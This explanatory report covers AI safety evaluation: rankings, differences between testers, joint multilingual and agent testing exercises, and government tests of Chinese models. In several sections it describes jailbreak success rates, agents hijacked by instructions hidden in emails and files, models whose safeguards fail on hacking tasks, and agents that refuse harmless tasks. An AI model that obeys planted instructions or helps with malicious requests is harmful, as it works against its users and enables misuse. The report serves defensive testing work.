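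The three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. Mistral, which is French, has the lowest score, even though France is second in Oxford's government ranking and the EU has some of the world's strictest AI laws. American companies have the top two grades, but a buyer who chose an American developer for that reason could end up with xAI, which scored below two of the three Chinese companies.

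This index also depends on judgement. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, each using their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. The five companies that answered its survey have the five highest scores. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence and counts as one of the 37 indicators.

A company's grade depends partly on its whistleblower policy and military contracts, so it is not a test of the company's model. These indicators may matter to the ministry, but they don't show whether the model gives claimants correct advice. A company with excellent policies can release a bad model, and an open-weight model may work well despite its maker's poor policies once the ministry has added its own safeguards.

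### The case for rankings, and some alternatives

The makers of rankings have a reasonable defence. A single number attracts attention that a table of 42 indicators would not, and a minister embarrassed by a low rank may pay for better statistics or hire more staff. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*, the team hopes its tool will encourage countries to collect better data. The makers of an index also have to state what they value, which a politician who calls a country "a world leader in AI" does not. Some results, such as the American and Chinese lead in the Tortoise index, hold under almost any choice of method.

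Makers could keep these benefits and be more honest about uncertainty by publishing a range of ranks for each country. Adeleke and colleagues calculated their ranking in 47 ways, varying how they rescaled, weighted and combined the scores, but they based the published ranges on a smaller set of methods close to their own.

| Country | Published rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6–11 |
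| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| India | 46 | 37–55 |

Norway is first under every method in that set. India could be ahead of China or behind it. The ranges would be wider for some countries if they included geometric averages, which multiply scores instead of adding them. An ordinary average lets a country with many policies make up for having almost no active civil society groups, but a geometric average lets it do so much less. The choice between them depends on whether strength in one area can replace strength in another. For example, a government that has many safety papers still needs testers to test a model.

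The World Internet Conference instead sorts countries into tiers. This avoids meaningless distinctions between scores such as 16.06 and 16.04, but it creates new ones between countries just above and just below a tier boundary.

For most decisions, profiles are more useful than rankings because they show a country's results side by side and let readers decide which ones matter. In Oxford's index, for example, Britain scores 100 for policy capacity and 69 for public sector adoption, while Estonia scores 96 and nearly 100. A ministry that wants advice on running a government chatbot should probably consult Estonian officials, even though Britain ranks third overall and Estonia 21st.

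## Why do two testers get different results from the same model?

Two testers usually get different results from the same model because they have given it different tests, even when the tests have the same name. A score depends on the model, the questions, the prompt, the software around the model, the amount of computing allowed and the judge that grades the answers. Testers can remove many of the differences by comparing their records and fixing mistakes, but others remain because people disagree about which answers are harmful.

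### From a question to a score

The tasks testers choose can affect the result more than anything they do afterwards. Suppose the labour ministry and a foreign institute both test whether a model helps people commit benefit fraud. The ministry writes its own questions, such as how to keep collecting a dead relative's payments. The institute uses a public benchmark on non-violent crime, with questions about money laundering and tax evasion. Both could honestly publish a "fraud score". *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which the same model solved about two-thirds of the hacking problems in one benchmark and about a tenth of those in another.

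Someone may then have to translate the questions, which can change their meaning. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to "forge" handwriting that became a request to "copy" it (*menyalin*) in Malay. A model that helps with the Malay version doesn't necessarily have weaker safeguards in Malay.

Next, the testers write a prompt around each question, perhaps with worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. They also choose sampling settings, such as temperature. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a higher temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often. A temperature of zero makes answers more repeatable, but they can still vary with how a provider groups requests on its servers, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,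 Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Providers may also run compressed copies of a model, so two testers who rent the same model from different companies may be testing slightly different versions.

On longer tasks, the tools and computing budget a tester gives the model also affect its score. CAISI (2026) notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. It thinks the likely reasons are differences in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools) and the token budget. CAISI used a simple agent built into Inspect and a budget of 500,000 tokens, by its own weighted count. A developer can build scaffolding that suits its model and let the model work for longer.

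CAISI's scores are a better guide to how models compare under equal conditions, while a developer's score may be closer to what a customer with good tools would get. Comparing CAISI's score for one model with a developer's score for another is a mistake.

The number of attempts can change a score even more. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five would score 20% on average, but 89% if the tester gives it ten attempts and counts any success. The ministry needs the average to test ordinary use and the higher figure to test what a criminal could extract.

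Finally, a person or another model has to mark the answers. Suppose the model replies that benefit fraud is illegal and then explains how people get away with it. One marker might treat the reply as a responsible warning and another as a set of instructions.

### The pilot of November 2024

The Network has run three joint exercises to study such differences. The United States took part only in the first.

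| | Pilot (November 2024) | Multilingual exercise (early 2025) | Agent exercise (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | The same nine members as in the multilingual exercise |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four unnamed models, two in each part |
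| Languages | 14, in one benchmark | 10 | 9, in the fraud and data-leak part |
| Tasks | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
| Disagreement between human and model judges | Not studied | Up to 18.9%, depending on language | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

The pilot used benchmarks that strong models had nearly mastered, because its purpose was to practise testing together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these results for two of them:

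| Tester | Maths (GSM8K), % correct | Reading (SQuAD2.0), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 |

On the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed these differences, the American and Singaporean scores were almost identical.

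The gap in reading scores came instead from differences in prompting. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team spent longer improving its prompt, gave more detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its score was more than nine points above the British one, although neither team had made a mistake. The American result is probably closer to what a skilled user could get from the model.

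The American team also tested general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were in English for every language, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap.

### The multilingual exercise

The second exercise took place in the months before February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts, but in some languages they covered only part of the set.

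The human markers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes didn't reveal which model was which. Scores in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English score. Both models did worst at resisting jailbreaks, especially outside English.

A third model marked the same answers and disagreed with the human markers in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, the rate was 5% or less. When they disagreed, it was most often because the model had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help.

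These percentages can make a judge sound better than it is. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human markers found 81 unacceptable, and the model judge caught only 41 of them, with no false alarms. A tester who relied on that judge would have reported that about 90% of the answers were acceptable, when the human figure was 80%. The Japanese team thought such a judge was promising for screening, but it missed about half of the unacceptable answers, so a person would still need to check its results.

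The human markers could also see the model judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The organisers of the next exercise kept the verdicts on a separate sheet.

### The agent exercise

The third exercise tested AI agents. Its main aim was to improve testing methods rather than rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* doesn't list the United States as a participant, but the testers used CAISI's version of one of the hacking benchmarks.

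One part of the testing covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. On average across the nine languages, a large closed model passed 46% of the tasks and a smaller open-weight model passed 23%. The failures included more than dangerous behaviour, because an agent failed if it didn't refuse a malicious request, but it could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or being unable to work the tools. Each language had only 156 tasks, so a model's score in a single language has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

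The model judges disagreed with human markers more often than in the multilingual exercise. This may be partly because the markers' main sheet no longer showed the judges' verdicts, although the markers could still consult them. Agents are also harder to judge, since the marker has to follow every step. The Japanese team's figures show that a judge can get many tasks wrong and still produce the right total. This table gives their percentages for one agent in English as numbers of passes.

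| Type of task | Human markers | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious request (93 tasks) | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request, but with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or website (38 tasks) | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request that the agent could handle unsafely (25 tasks) | 17 | 17 |
| All tasks (156) | 88 (56%) | 88 (56%) |

The judge was too lenient with malicious requests and too strict with hidden instructions, and the two errors happened to cancel out in the totals. The judge must have disagreed with the human markers on at least 30 tasks. A tester who compared only the totals would have concluded the judge was perfect.

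In the other part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking problems, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) and Seah and colleagues. They gave each model ten attempts at each problem and changed one condition at a time. The results were somewhat surprising:

- **Prompts and tools.** Extra reasoning instructions made no significant difference overall. Nor did removing a single tool, because the agents usually found a way around the loss.
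- **Temperature.** One model's average score on the easier benchmark fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the other model's score changed little. The report's closing summary swaps the two models, but its detailed results are clear about which one was sensitive.
- **Budget.** Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. One model often used its whole budget repeating plans that had already failed.
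- **Attempts.** On the easier benchmark, each model solved about half of the problems on some attempts but not on others. A single attempt would therefore have been a poor guide to what the models could do.

The finding about budgets may already be out of date. In mid-2026, UK AISI reported that raising the compute limit does change an agent's measured ability, and also how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. Newer models are probably better at using the extra tokens, so a tester with a small compute budget could underestimate the best models more than the weaker ones.

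Some failures came from faults in the tests rather than from the models. The instructions for one problem were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake ruined four of one agent's ten attempts. A search for error messages found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. These faults didn't necessarily cause all of those failures, because a better model might have worked around many of them.

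### Why a model can be safer in one language than another

Models learn from much more text in some languages than in others, and their developers may also do more safety training in those languages. In the multilingual exercise, Japanese testers' attempts to make one of the models ignore its instructions worked 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The Korean team found 127 attacks that worked in only one language, 98 in Korean and 29 in English.

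A model can also seem safe because it doesn't understand the question. The Canadian team that checked Telugu noted that many answers counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt. In the agent exercise, the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team thought the agents were just worse at following instructions in Farsi. If so, the agents could become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

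A model may not answer in the language being tested. One model answered 62% of one set of Japanese prompts in English. Politeness also affects results. Refusals in Farsi often began with an explanation, and the model judge usually missed any refusal that wasn't in the first sentence. A tester who relied on that judge would have underestimated how often the models refused.

A country that relies on English tests can't correct for this by subtracting a few points from the score, because models aren't always safest in English. In the multilingual exercise, both models handled privacy questions worse in English than in several other languages. Averages can also hide important differences on particular tests. The overall gap between French and English was only about one point, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points better in English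 at resisting attacks.

The labour ministry could still learn something from an English report about the model's knowledge and how it responds to well-known attacks. But when the engineers test the model in their own language, they should have two people mark each answer. They should also repeat the test whenever they change the model, since improving its language skills could reveal weaknesses that had been hidden by its poor command of the language.

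### What the Network has agreed

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, which AISI describes. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they run it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat it
- choose prompts and settings that suit its purpose
- check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
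- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- include estimates of uncertainty and design tests with real conditions in mind
- consider different languages and cultures.

Members could agree on these points without sharing the same goals. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". AISI's account of the same agreement emphasises trust and confident adoption.

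The best-practice document of July 2026 gives more detailed instructions. It builds on a NIST draft, so the United States has shaped the common method despite missing two of the three exercises. Perhaps the document's most useful advice is to avoid tuning prompts on the questions that produce the final score. It recommends exploring with two to five questions, tuning prompts on 70–80% of the set, and saving the remaining 20–30% for the final test. With 500 questions, the ministry might use five to explore, 350 to tune and 145 for the final test. A score of 80% on those 145 would have a margin of error of about six or seven points.

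The Network also advises evaluators to check model judges against human judgements on a representative sample, start with small trial runs, and keep full records of both the answers and the judging. Evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, investigate any large gap, and look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online. These steps would catch many of the faults in the joint exercises, but the guidance doesn't cover agent tests in depth, and people and model judges disagreed most on those tests.

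In February the Network left five questions open:

- Should evaluators base their tests on a theory of how an ability could lead to real harm?
- What should they prioritise?
- What information should they share?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems rather than just models?

According to AISI, the French, Canadian and Singaporean institutes had published their own answers to the questions about priorities, sharing and whole systems by July. The July guidance leaves open what small testers can safely skip and whether cheaper versions of tests are good enough. It is also unclear how to measure whether a model has recognised a test without saying so. Members plan to work next on common practices for testing agents.

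### Mistakes and different ideas of harm

With better methods, testers can remove most of the differences caused by faulty software, mistranslation or too few attempts, and can explain those caused by deliberate choices, such as how much effort to put into a prompt. But two careful testers may still disagree about whether the same answer is harmful.

Some of these disagreements come from differences between national laws. One prompt in the multilingual exercise treated the text of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that supplied the poem there would have done nothing wrong.

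Other disagreements are about how much help is too much. The French and English markers saw similar answers about how a fictional agent might disable copyright protection. The French marker thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, but the English marker didn't. In another case, a model explained how to make a fake video of a public figure and added a warning. This was acceptable under the shared rules, but the marker who applied them wasn't convinced. The agent exercise raised similar questions, such as whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, or whether it is always unsafe to unblock a website. Officials in a country that censors the internet might answer the second question very differently from officials elsewhere.

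Vij and colleagues report that in the multilingual exercise, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' answers rather than from the markers' judgement. But those markers had shared guidelines and discussed difficult cases, so testers who write their own rules would probably disagree more often. Even within the Korean team, four reviewers sometimes disagreed, and individual reviewers sometimes changed their minds.

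Two testers can find out why their results differ by exchanging transcripts and marking each other's. If they mark the same answers differently, they disagree about the marking rules or how to apply them. If their marks match, the difference in their original scores comes from the questions, the settings or chance.

They can also publish separate figures instead of a single "safety" score. In the agent exercise, a single pass rate combined refusals of malicious requests with completion of harmless ones, and the Korean team recommended reporting refusals separately. For the ministry, one figure could show how often the model helps with fraud and another how often it turns away an honest claimant. Two governments could then use the same test even if one worries more about fraud and the other about unpaid benefits.

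## What have American and British government tests of Chinese models found?

American and British government testers have found that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about four to eight months, depending on the model and the tests. Chinese models' safeguards usually stop fewer dangerous requests than those of American models. CAISI also found heavy political censorship in one model's Chinese answers but much less in its English ones. The worst security results date from 2025, and a Chinese model that CAISI tested in July 2026 resisted some attacks far better.

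In the table, "hijacking" means that an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. CAISI ran all the tests except the two marked otherwise.

| Model and date of results | Ability | Resistance to hijacking | Safeguards | Political censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | Far weaker than American models | Far weaker than American models | Four times as many misleading narratives as American models |
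| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Somewhat better than DeepSeek V3.1 | Not reported | Not reported | Heavy in Chinese, light in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | About 8 months behind | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | About 6 months behind overall, 4 in hacking | Withstood all public attacks | Mixed | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (UK AISI, July 2026) | 4 to 7 months behind in hacking | Not reported | Rarely got in the testers' way | Not reported |
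| Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026) | Well behind the best American models in hacking | Not reported | Did not stop hacking tasks | Not reported |
| GLM-5.3 (September 2026) | Best open-weight model in hacking | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The results published since December 2025 have focused on the models' abilities, and increasingly on hacking. They include little about how 2026 Chinese models handle political questions.

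### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

In its first large test of Chinese models, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap in ability was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1.

That comparison matters less to a buyer who wants a model to download, because the best American model was closed. A closer rival was gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CAISI later published scores for gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.1 on eight benchmarks. Gpt-oss did better on the two hacking benchmarks, and DeepSeek did better on the other six. For example, DeepSeek scored 54.8% at fixing software bugs, against 42.6% for gpt-oss.

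DeepSeek's models did much worse on security. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of them, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The test used 190 political questions, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since four times a very small rate may still be small.

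In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in four languages. When tested in Chinese, the model's answers on sensitive subjects agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with about 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek test, so these scores can't be compared with DeepSeek's.

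The labour ministry's claimants will rarely ask a benefits chatbot about Chinese politics and wouldn't write in Chinese. But results differ so much between languages that the engineers can't assume a result from any of these four languages would hold in their own.

CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which fits some of the scores better than others. Both models scored 40% on one hacking benchmark, but on the other Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%. On one of the two maths benchmarks, Kimi scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%.

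### How CAISI puts ability on one scale

By 2026, CAISI was combining its benchmarks into a single ability score for each model. It uses a form of item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, which estimates students' abilities and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. CAISI gives the chance that a model solves a task as:

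p = σ(θ − δ)

The symbol θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns the difference between them into a probability of success, which is 50% when the two are equal. For its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI collected results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and calculated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the data.

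The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this formula, they equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio between their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI reports ability in points, and 400 points mean ten times the odds:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If DeepSeek solves a harder task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time.

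The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, apparently confusing probability with odds. The description can't be right in general, because a model that already solves half the tasks can't solve ten times as many.

Each of the two scores has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, GPT-5.5's odds are between 11 and 18 times DeepSeek's, so GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, with a margin of error of 46 points, so DeepSeek's 51-point lead over it could be due to chance.

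The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every subject. CAISI says the formula predicts results well, but a single number hides how unevenly DeepSeek V4 Pro compares with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's model matched GPT-5.5 on one maths benchmark, at 96%, but solved less than half as many hacking tasks. The separate scores are more useful to a buyer who needs a model for one kind of work.

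### Was DeepSeek V4 Pro two months behind or eight?

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The main reason for the difference is that they used different benchmarks. These are some of CAISI's results:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
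|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's claim to have caught up with Opus 4.6 looks fair on the science and maths benchmarks. V4 Pro is 14 to 17 points behind on the last three benchmarks, which DeepSeek's report did not include.

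DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks on which its model did well, as any company might in a launch report. It may also have tuned the model for well-known tests, or the model may have seen some of the public questions during training. Such contamination is less likely with PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, or with the ARC-AGI-2 questions CAISI used, which few outsiders have seen. But contamination can't explain the whole gap, because the hacking benchmark uses challenges from a public website. V4 Pro may be better at exam questions than at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles.

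The estimated lag also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave each of its five subjects equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning benchmark in the published table, counted for as much as the three maths benchmarks together. DeepSeek was close to the frontier in maths and far behind on ARC-AGI-2. Giving every benchmark the same weight would probably shorten the lag, though it's hard to say by how much. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

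The ministry could reasonably accept both figures, because they come from different sets of tests. DeepSeek was two months behind on the tests it chose to report and eight months behind on a broader set that includes new problems.

### GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and NIST (2026) published the centre's test results for it a month later. This test is the most complete of the 2026 tests because it covers ability, hijacking and safeguards.

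CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, so Z.ai's claim failed on a private test in much the same way as DeepSeek's.

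The separate scores don't really support the conclusion that China cut its overall lag from eight months to six between April and June. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on all seven benchmarks outside hacking. Much of the apparent improvement probably comes from GLM-5.2's better hacking scores and from a change in the tests, since CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek's weakest benchmarks.

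GLM-5.2 did much better on hijacking tests than DeepSeek had the year before. CAISI placed malicious instructions in simulated emails, calendar events and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and used whichever worked best against each model. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that kept inventing new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. These results are encouraging for a ministry whose chatbot would read documents from strangers, although the second test covered only one malicious task.

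GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers used a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten hacking tasks to carry out as an agent, without stating a criminal purpose, it refused none. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how useful they would be to an attacker.

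In these safeguard comparisons, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters their developers run, and the Chinese models as a user would download them, without extra filters. This is a fair comparison of what each user would have to get past, but part of the difference comes from the filters rather than the models' training. If the ministry hosted GLM-5.2, it could add its own filter. A criminal who hosted it could also remove the model's refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

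### Britain's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI tested both models' hacking abilities with its own tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, which put it four months behind, close to CAISI's result. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models did worse in a long simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. UK AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations. UK AISI also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

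The institute made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated their capabilities. The models' safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but it usually complied after a few more attempts.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together after Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026. They published first results a week later, before Moonshot planned to release the weights, so they presumably used a hosted version. They ran only some of their usual hacking tests, and gave the hosting arrangements as the reason.

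| Hacking result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. The simulated network had no defenders, so completing the attack doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the tasks.

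Kimi K3's overall hacking score is much less certain than the other models' because it depends only on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. Small differences on that benchmark also mean little. In CAISI's own report, dated two weeks earlier, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% rather than 24%. A change of that size would not eliminate Kimi K3's eight-point lead.

The latest Chinese model in the published results of the American centre, CAISI, is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, according to NIST. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Japan's AI safety institute also tested the model and found that its ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according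 to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### What "months behind" measures

A lag in months is the time between a model's release and the release of an earlier leading model that performed about as well. Estimates differ because researchers choose different models, subjects and dates.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models using the research group Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

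| Source | Model | What the estimate covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four subjects | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

These figures can't show a trend, because each row uses different tests. UK AISI's own tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 are better evidence that the gap has narrowed. They showed a lag of six to ten months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months for general performance, based on other organisations' data. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, suggested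 five to seven months in June 2026.

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while UK AISI and Barry compare open-weight models with closed ones. Their results are similar because the best open-weight models have been Chinese. The Chinese models' lag may have as much to do with the kind of company that publishes its weights as with the company's country. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, for example, scored below its closed GPT-5 on all eight benchmarks for which CAISI published both models' results.

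A model that is only a few months behind can also be much less capable. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking when CAISI compared it with Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made one of the largest jumps that UK AISI had ever measured. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. UK AISI therefore warns against using its estimate to predict when open-weight models will make the same jump.

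All these estimates use the dates when companies released their models. If a company waits three months to release a finished model, it looks three months further behind than it is or, if it is the leader, three months less far ahead.

### Criticisms of CAISI's methods

The most obvious reason for suspicion is CAISI's role, which NIST describes as part of its work to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". When the DeepSeek results came out, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A test of three models from one Chinese company can't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general, which would include, for example, a French model that nobody had tested.

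The centre later reported some results that favour Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on most benchmarks, and no public attack could hijack GLM-5.2. UK AISI, which has no duty to promote American companies, tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability with its own tasks and got almost the same result as the centre. The two institutes cooperate closely, so this isn't completely independent confirmation, but it makes deliberate distortion of the scores unlikely. A mandate to promote national industry is more likely to affect which models the centre tests and how politicians describe the results.

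Outsiders can't check the private tests, which had a large effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag. CAISI says, in partial answer to this criticism, that it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. If so, it didn't choose them because DeepSeek had done badly on them. A tester could still commit to a set that happened to suit American models, and unless it publishes the list beforehand, readers have to trust that it made the commitment.

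CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, to show that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond and a maths benchmark. This is good evidence against a basic fault, such as a damaged copy of the model. It's weaker evidence that the models were run properly on PortBench or the hacking tests, where a model has to use tools for a long time and the software around it matters much more.

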